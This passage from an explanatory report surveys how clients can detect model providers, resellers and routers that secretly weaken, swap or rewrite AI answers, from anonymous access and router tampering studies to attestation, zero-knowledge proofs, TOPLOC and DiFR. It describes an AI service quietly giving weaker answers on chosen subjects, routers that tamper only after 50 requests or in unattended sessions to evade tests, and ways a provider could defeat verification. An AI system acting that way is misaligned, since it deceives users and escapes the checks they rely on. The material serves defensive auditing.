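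Random checks are still weak against rare alterations. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as a normal user and sends random queries. The method assumes that a dishonest service misbehaves on at least 10% of them and does so to save money or charge more, so it doesn't cover a service that would pay extra to harm a particular client.

### When a service can't tell clients apart

Selective poisoning requires the service to tell suspects from everyone else. If everything the service saw of a suspect's request was equally likely to have come from an ordinary customer, any rule it used would flag both equally often. In the earlier formula for the innocent share of flagged sessions, c would equal w and the result would be 1 − p. With 1% of clients as targets, 99% of those flagged would be innocent. The service could then only poison everyone, no one, or clients chosen at random.

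Partial resemblance also helps. Let δ be the largest possible gap between the chance that a target's request falls into some category and the chance that an ordinary request does. Whatever categories the service uses, the share of targets it catches satisfies

c ≤ w + δ

If δ is 0.05 and the service is willing to flag 1% of ordinary clients, it can catch at most 6% of its targets. If 1% of all clients were targets, at least 94% of the clients it flags would be ordinary ones. This protection weakens when the service can link requests, because small differences add up. Over 50 linked requests, δ can reach 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92.

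One way to prevent linking is to separate a client's identity from what it asks. Thomson and Wood (2024), in *Oblivious HTTP*, define an internet standard that does this with two intermediaries:

1. The client encrypts its request so that only a gateway, which sits in front of the service, can read it.
2. It sends the encrypted request to a relay. The relay knows the client's network address but can't read the request.
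3. The relay forwards the request to the gateway, which can read it but sees only the relay's address.
4. The answer returns by the same path, also encrypted.

The relay and the gateway must not share the information they hold, so different organisations should run them. The IETF, the standards body, explains that an ordinary proxy is a poor substitute. The proxy can read everything if the traffic isn't encrypted. If it is encrypted, the client needs a new, slow connection for each request to keep the service from linking the requests.

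A paid service also needs to know that the client has paid. Anonymous credentials can prove this through blind signatures. In a simple version, the service has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by N. The keys are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number. When the client pays, it picks a random token m and a random number r and sends m·rᵉ. The service raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. The client divides by r to get mᵈ, which is the service's signature on m. When the client spends the token, the service can verify the signature and reject a token it has already accepted. It can't tell which purchase the token came from, because r hid m when the service signed it.

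Few model providers offer anonymous access. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) attributes this to their business model, which requires them to identify customers, measure their use and moderate it. Even with anonymous access, the provider still sees the prompt, which may be enough to recognise the client.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real conversations stripped of account names and other technical details. They tried to match conversations from the most recent quarter to earlier ones from known users. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding agents, and for up to 10% of the several hundred or more chat users. In both groups, they falsely recognised no more than 10% of the users who weren't in the earlier data. Rewriting the prompts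 to hide names and personal style made almost no difference. The provider in this study tries hard to identify its users but answers them honestly, so the results cover loss of anonymity, not altered answers.

Some detectors don't depend on the user's identity. Under Anthropic's hidden limits, an anonymous user who asked about training clusters could have received the same weakened answer as anyone else.

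Mixing real requests with decoys has the same limitation. *SharedRequest* (2026) groups similar requests from many users, adds decoys, and sends the provider the shuffled set, so the group shares the cost of the decoys. The provider can't tell who sent which request or which ones are real, but it can still alter every answer on a chosen subject.

### Hiding the question itself

For stored data, a client can hide even the subject. Private information retrieval lets a client fetch one record from a database without revealing which record it wants. In a simple form, two servers that don't cooperate hold copies of the same database:

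1. The database holds the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1, and the client wants the third.
2. It picks a random set of positions, say {1, 2}, and asks server A whether the bits there contain an odd number of ones. They are 1 and 0, so A answers "odd".
3. It adds the position it wants, or removes it if it is already in the set, and asks server B about {1, 2, 3}. Those bits are 1, 0 and 1, so B answers "even".
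4. The answers differ, so the third bit is 1. If they had matched, it would have been 0.

Each server sees only a random set of positions. A dishonest server can give a false answer, but it can't single out requests for the third bit. The client would also need anonymity, because a server could still target it by identity.

The method doesn't work for generated answers, because a language model computes each answer from the prompt instead of fetching it from a fixed list of records. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) notes that users of hosted models must send their prompts verbatim. Cryptographers have built ways to run a model on a prompt that the provider can't read, but Pham and colleagues think these require too much computation for normal use. Hiding the prompt also wouldn't prevent the provider from running a worse model for everyone.

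### Protection for copiers, and declared identity

Anonymous access protects people who distil a model without permission just as well as it protects auditors. Credentials that can't be linked would remove the payment and account evidence that Anthropic says it used to trace copying. They would also make it hard to suspend a user who repeatedly asks for help with something dangerous. A service could limit how many tokens each customer buys, but it couldn't see what each customer used them for. Providers therefore have legitimate reasons not to issue anonymous credentials, and honest clients can't get them any other way.

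The opposite approach is for the client to identify itself and agree with the service on what it will receive. Anthropic lets approved biology researchers use the unrestricted Claude Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme, according to Silicon Canals. Such an agreement should reduce false positives, since the service no longer has to guess the client's purpose from its prompts. A contract can also require the service to tell the client whenever it limits an answer, and the client can enforce it. However, approval takes time and may be out of reach for a student or a small company.

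A client that declares its identity also lets the service identify exactly whose answers to alter, should it break the agreement. A platform that opens a special API for auditors can identify its auditors in the same way. A client with such an agreement should still check some of the answers it receives, or ask an independent organisation to compare them with those that ordinary customers get.

### The most exposed tasks

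Selective poisoning is most dangerous where answers are hard to verify and people or programs act on them without review. Code with thorough tests is relatively safe. A program that reads competitors' prices every night and resets a shop's own prices before anyone arrives is much more exposed. So is a company that has a model summarise thousands of complaints and never opens the originals. Advice on building a training system, which Anthropic's hidden limits targeted, may take weeks of expensive computing to prove wrong. Review helps only if the reviewer has something to compare with the answer. A manager who reads a fluent summary without the document will probably approve it.

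In the simple model, the expected damage per request was f × q × d. If the client catches a share v of the altered answers before acting on them, the damage falls to

f × q × d × (1 − v)

A client can therefore do most of its checking where d is large. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. Of these, 100 are payment approvals, where a wrong answer costs $500, and 9,900 are photograph labels, where a wrong answer costs five cents. If the service falsifies 8% of the answers, the expected monthly loss is $4,000 on the payments and about $40 on the photographs. Having a person check the 100 payments against the original invoices would prevent about 99% of the loss.

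## Resellers, routers and proof of which model ran

The checks described so far treat the service as a single party, but many clients reach a model through one or more other companies, each of which can change an answer before passing it on. Proof of which model ran and of what happened to its answer afterwards would be better evidence than a client's own checks.

### The chain between client and model

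A reseller sells access to another company's model, often at a discount or in a country the provider doesn't serve. A router, also called a relay or gateway, is software that gives the client one address and one key for many models. It receives a request, picks an account with a model provider, forwards the request under that account, returns the answer and records how many tokens to bill. Many companies have good reasons to use routers, such as switching providers when one is down.

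Resellers and routers can form a chain. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study of malicious routers, gives an example that *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) repeats. A developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets keys from a larger aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. The developer chooses only the reseller and can't see the rest of the chain.

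These companies can read the traffic despite encryption. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the client's encrypted (TLS) connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router holds the request and the answer as ordinary text and can store or rewrite either. Some changes, such as converting an answer to another format, are a normal part of the service, but the client has no original to compare with the answer it receives.

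A chain also makes it harder to know who has been flagged. The provider sees the reseller's account but not the customers using it. If the provider's detector flags that account, all of those customers could receive altered answers, and the reseller might not know.

### Routers that rewrite commands

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers: 28 bought from online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and gave the agent realistic programming tasks. They executed every command that came back and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. A router counted as malicious only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

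One of the 28 paid routers and eight of the free ones did this, about 2% of the total. The paid sample is too small for a useful estimate, since its result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. Someone also used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait in traffic through 17 of the free routers.

Two of the free routers tampered only under certain conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one left the first 50 requests alone, so a short test would have found nothing wrong. The other altered commands only when the agent was running without anyone approving each command. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* adds that this router also did so only for projects written in Rust or Go.

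This router is the clearest documented case of a service that altered answers because no person was supervising the client. Anthropic's hidden limits depended on the subject of the request, and Google has never confirmed that it falsifies results for programs. The router's purpose also appears to have been different, since replacing commands is a way to take over a client's computer, not to prevent copying.

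Unattended sessions are common in at least part of this market. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. Of the 440 coding sessions they observed, 401 were running with automatic approval. People whose traffic ends up on an insecure router may be less careful than most, so the share elsewhere could be lower. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested 400 tampering samples on four coding agents and found that such attacks work especially well in the agents' most autonomous mode.

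The count of nine malicious routers is probably too low for this sample, because the researchers could find a hidden condition only if their tests happened to meet it. But the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out routers that large companies run for themselves, so the 2% doesn't apply to routers in general.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), screened 3,332 answers from 20 relays and confirmed no injected code. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of relays were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The study also sent single, harmless requests and didn't execute the commands that came back, so it could have missed a router that tampers only during long unattended sessions.

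Clients can block some tampering themselves. In an artificial benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allows downloads and installations only from an approved list. It stopped every altered command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter could get around it every time. A detector for unusual commands caught 89% of plain alterations and about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. Neither defence can show that a command is the one the model wrote.

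### Resellers that misstate the model

It is simpler for a dishonest reseller to charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one than to rewrite commands. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that get around the official providers' regional limits and don't say where they get their access. Starting with papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and identified 17 such resellers in 187 research papers.

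The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a tool that identifies models by their answers to unusual prompts. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the result did not match the advertised model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly rejected 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, errors would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures.

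The tool is less reliable at identifying which model a reseller used instead. At two resellers, it matched GPT-5 to an open model with nine billion weights, but these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition maths, which a model that small could hardly do. In four other cases, it matched the endpoint to a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to use. The failed checks are good evidence that something differed from the official service, but weaker evidence of a particular fraud.

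An endpoint could also pass the identity test and still give much worse answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. The drop was almost the same at all three, which could also mean they shared a supplier.

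Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with factual questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper ones tended to get wrong. Answers clearly differed from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two groups about 7% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model.

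They also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Account balances showed that at least one of them charged for the extra tokens. The relay may have added hidden instructions or simply inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which from the bill. Four relays returned commands for the client's tools even though the requests had forbidden tool use, but none did so in the second round.

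Neither study tested whether a reseller treats some customers differently from others, so neither is evidence of selective poisoning. Comparing answers also cannot show which company in the chain made the change.

### Signed answers

A digital signature would let the client detect changes made after an answer left the provider. The provider signs each answer with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. If a router changes even a single character, the check fails, and the router can't sign the changed answer without the secret key.

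Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool it calls, the details of that call and a random number chosen by the client. The random number, or nonce, stops a router from reusing an old signed answer. They compare the scheme to DKIM, which mail servers use to sign email.

The proposed signature doesn't cover the client's prompt. A router could therefore edit the prompt, forward it with the original nonce and return a validly signed answer to the edited version. To prevent this, the provider would also have to sign a hash of the prompt it received. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code.

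A valid signature proves who sent an answer, but not whether the provider weakened it. If Anthropic had signed Claude Fable 5's answers in June 2026, every weakened answer would have carried a valid signature. Signatures would still help in a dispute, because a provider couldn't deny sending an answer it had signed, and two customers could compare signed answers to the same question.

### Attestation, step by step

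Attestation can show which software produced or handled an answer. It relies on a processor that can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. Xie and colleagues describe the process:

1. The processor computes a hash of the exact program it has loaded into the enclave. This hash is the measurement, and changing one line of the program changes it completely.
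2. The client sends a fresh nonce. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key for the connection.
3. The client checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the program it expects.
4. The client encrypts its request so that only this enclave can read it.

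The client needs to know the expected measurement in advance. If the source code is public, anyone can read it, build the program and compute the measurement. A client that skips this step learns only that the enclave is running some unknown program.

Xie and colleagues used this method to build AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or alter what passes through it. Only the 851 lines of code that handle the text run inside the enclave. The operator's software still manages accounts and billing, but it has no access to the text and can't redirect it. AEGIS blocked every kind of router attack that Liu and colleagues described and added about six milliseconds per request.

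AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest. It lets the router's operator choose which of the operator's provider accounts handles a request. If the provider has flagged one of those accounts, the operator could send a particular client's requests through it, and every check in AEGIS would still pass.

Covering the provider too would require running the model itself in an enclave, with a measurement that included its weights, system prompt and settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for open models. A skilled attacker may still extract secrets from an enclave through physical access to the chip or by studying its timing closely.

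### When the attested program contains the detector

Attestation identifies the program running in an enclave, and the enclave ensures that the program runs as written, but neither shows that the program treats clients honestly. Suppose a provider attests a server that contains the detector and the poisoning rule from the simple model. The measurement would be genuine and identical for every client, and all the client's checks would succeed, but the server would still apply the poisoning rule.

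Attestation therefore protects a client from selective poisoning only if someone the client trusts can inspect everything that determines the answer, not just the code. If the threshold is in a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, the provider can set it too high to flag anyone during the inspection and lower it later. The provider could also hide a rule in an unmeasured system prompt, or in a list of suspect accounts that the program downloads while it runs.

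AEGIS shows how a designer can close such gaps. The operator's software can exchange only 18 defined pieces of information with the enclave, and none can contain conversation text or a new destination. Xie and colleagues also planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten. A complete model server has far more than 851 lines, so an inspector would probably miss more.

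A model's weights are even harder to inspect. The DOGe method puts its defence against copying into the teacher's last layer, and a provider could similarly train a model to give weak answers on one subject. The measurement would confirm that the weights hadn't changed, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. An inspector would have to test the model on that subject. The result would at least hold for every other client who sees the same measurement, because the weights are fixed.

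Inspection also conflicts with the provider's interests, because publishing its detector would help copiers avoid it. Anthropic made this argument against visible safeguards. The provider could let an independent auditor inspect the code in private and publish only the approved measurement, but clients would then have to trust the auditor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret information it used. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) outlines how zkLLM, a 2024 system, uses such proofs. The model's owner first commits to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The owner can then prove that an answer came from those weights.

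This would suit closed models such as Claude, whose weights outsiders don't have. If the provider published a single commitment for all its customers, it couldn't secretly run a different model for those it had flagged. Customers would still have to trust that the committed model was a good one.

The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM took roughly 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. Ordinary generation took less than 0.1 seconds per token. *DiFR* gives more exact figures of 803 seconds for the proof and 986 seconds for the commitment. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, but this is probably a mistake, since the other two accounts give it as the time needed to produce one.

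Ong and colleagues multiplied these times by 2,000 and concluded that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for one stage and 18 for the other. That estimate may be too high, because the 15-minute proof covered a text of 2,048 tokens. A provider that proved its finished answer in a single pass might need minutes instead of weeks, though it would also have to prove how it picked each token. Even 15 minutes is far too long for a chat or for an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

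Later published proof times are no more practical. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with seven billion weights. That system handles many kinds of model, so the figure isn't directly comparable with zkLLM's. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, and its proofs grow only slowly as the computation gets larger. According to the paper, contracts are currently customers' only way to deter a provider from swapping models.

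### Rechecking a sample with the model's weights

If the client or an auditor has the model's weights, it can rerun some of the work instead. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC for this purpose:

1. The provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes.
2. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the finished answer. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
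3. The verifier compares its activations with the provider's. It allows for small differences in rounding.

In honest runs on various chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, which gives a number's approximate size. This was below the limit of 38. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they swapped the model, so TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. If each result is based on about 400 answers, the number of prompts in the hardware tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

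TOPLOC adds little overhead. For a 500-token answer, the provider would send about four kilobytes of extra data and spend about 0.13 seconds preparing it. Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC may miss slight prompt changes or small amounts of fine-tuning. A provider could plausibly use either to weaken an answer.

A dishonest provider can also defeat the check completely by producing a false answer with any method, running the genuine model over the finished text and sending the verifier the resulting activations. These will match perfectly, because they show only that the genuine model processed the text, not that it wrote it. The extra pass reduces the savings from using a cheap model, but it is a small expense for a provider that wants to harm a particular client.

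*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Its main method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the verifier to share a seed, a number from which both can generate the same random noise. The software adds this noise to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. In the earlier example, the score for "Canberra" is about 3.9 higher than the score for "Sydney". If T is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.5 to "Canberra" and 1.4 to "Sydney", "Canberra" still leads by 3.0, so a provider that returned "Sydney" would have broken the rule. The rule does select "Sydney" for about 2% of seeds, and the verifier can tell these cases from violations. If someone changes the probabilities to 0.80 for "Canberra" and 0.19 for "Sydney", about 17% of seeds will produce a "Sydney"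 that the genuine model would not have produced.

Rounding can reverse the order of two closely matched tokens, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens still matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect milder compression of the model's working memory. For one of the three models tested, it couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs included different kinds of chip.

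Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider beyond using an agreed seed. The paper's other method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods of its kind. But like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show that the model generated the text.

These methods also work with the random checks described earlier, in which the verifier picks which real answers to check after they arrive. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of strangers' computers, used TOPLOC this way. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The project paid for valid work and penalised invalid work.

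Such penalties work only against cheating for profit. If a provider saves one cent by cheating on an answer and the verifier checks one answer in 100, a penalty of about $1 makes cheating unprofitable. An adversary who gains $10,000 from one false answer would accept a 1% risk of losing $1.

### Which proof catches which alteration

The table assumes that the client does all the necessary checks. For attestation, it also assumes that someone has inspected the code, weights, prompt and settings. Several entries are based on how the methods work rather than on experiments, because neither TOPLOC nor DiFR reports a test against steering vectors.

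| Alteration | Signed answer | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | If a reseller did it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the provider reruns the real model | Yes, given enough tokens |
| Edited prompt | If a router did it and the signature covers the prompt | Yes | Yes, if the proof covers the client's prompt | Large edits, with the same exception | Probably |
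| Steering | No | Yes, if the inspector finds it | Yes | Probably if strong, with the same exception | Probably |
| Answer changed after the model wrote it | If a router did it | Yes, if the client's connection ends in the enclave | Yes, if it covers the choice of tokens | Often, with the same exception | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| False retrieved content | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the methods detects false retrieved content, because the model can process a false page correctly. An attested agent could at least keep a reliable record of what a website sent. If that record contained a false price, the client would know that the model's provider hadn't invented it.

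### What clients can get in 2026

When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed its models' tool calls. None of the four agent programs they tested checked whether a router had altered a command.

Xie and colleagues write that existing attested gateways attest a larger program than necessary, often one that changes the text it handles. They also write that these gateways let the client check the attestation only after sending its request, when a dishonest operator could already have read the request.

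Clients of open models have better options. *DiFR* comes with software that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A client can also use the method without the provider's help by switching randomness off in its requests and replaying the answers on a trusted copy of the model. But a provider could notice that a client always switches randomness off and treat that client as an auditor.

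Some resellers now display badges claiming that their models have passed verification, but the badges give clients no evidence to check. Several websites offer to test resellers. Wu and colleagues found that the public descriptions of the monitoring sites they reviewed lacked the validation data and false-alarm rates needed to interpret the sites' scores.

A client can't rerun a closed model itself. If the provider sells to it directly, the client can remove the risk from resellers and routers by buying from the provider. The risk from the provider remains, and unless the provider offers attestation or proofs, the client has to rely on its contract and on checking the answers.
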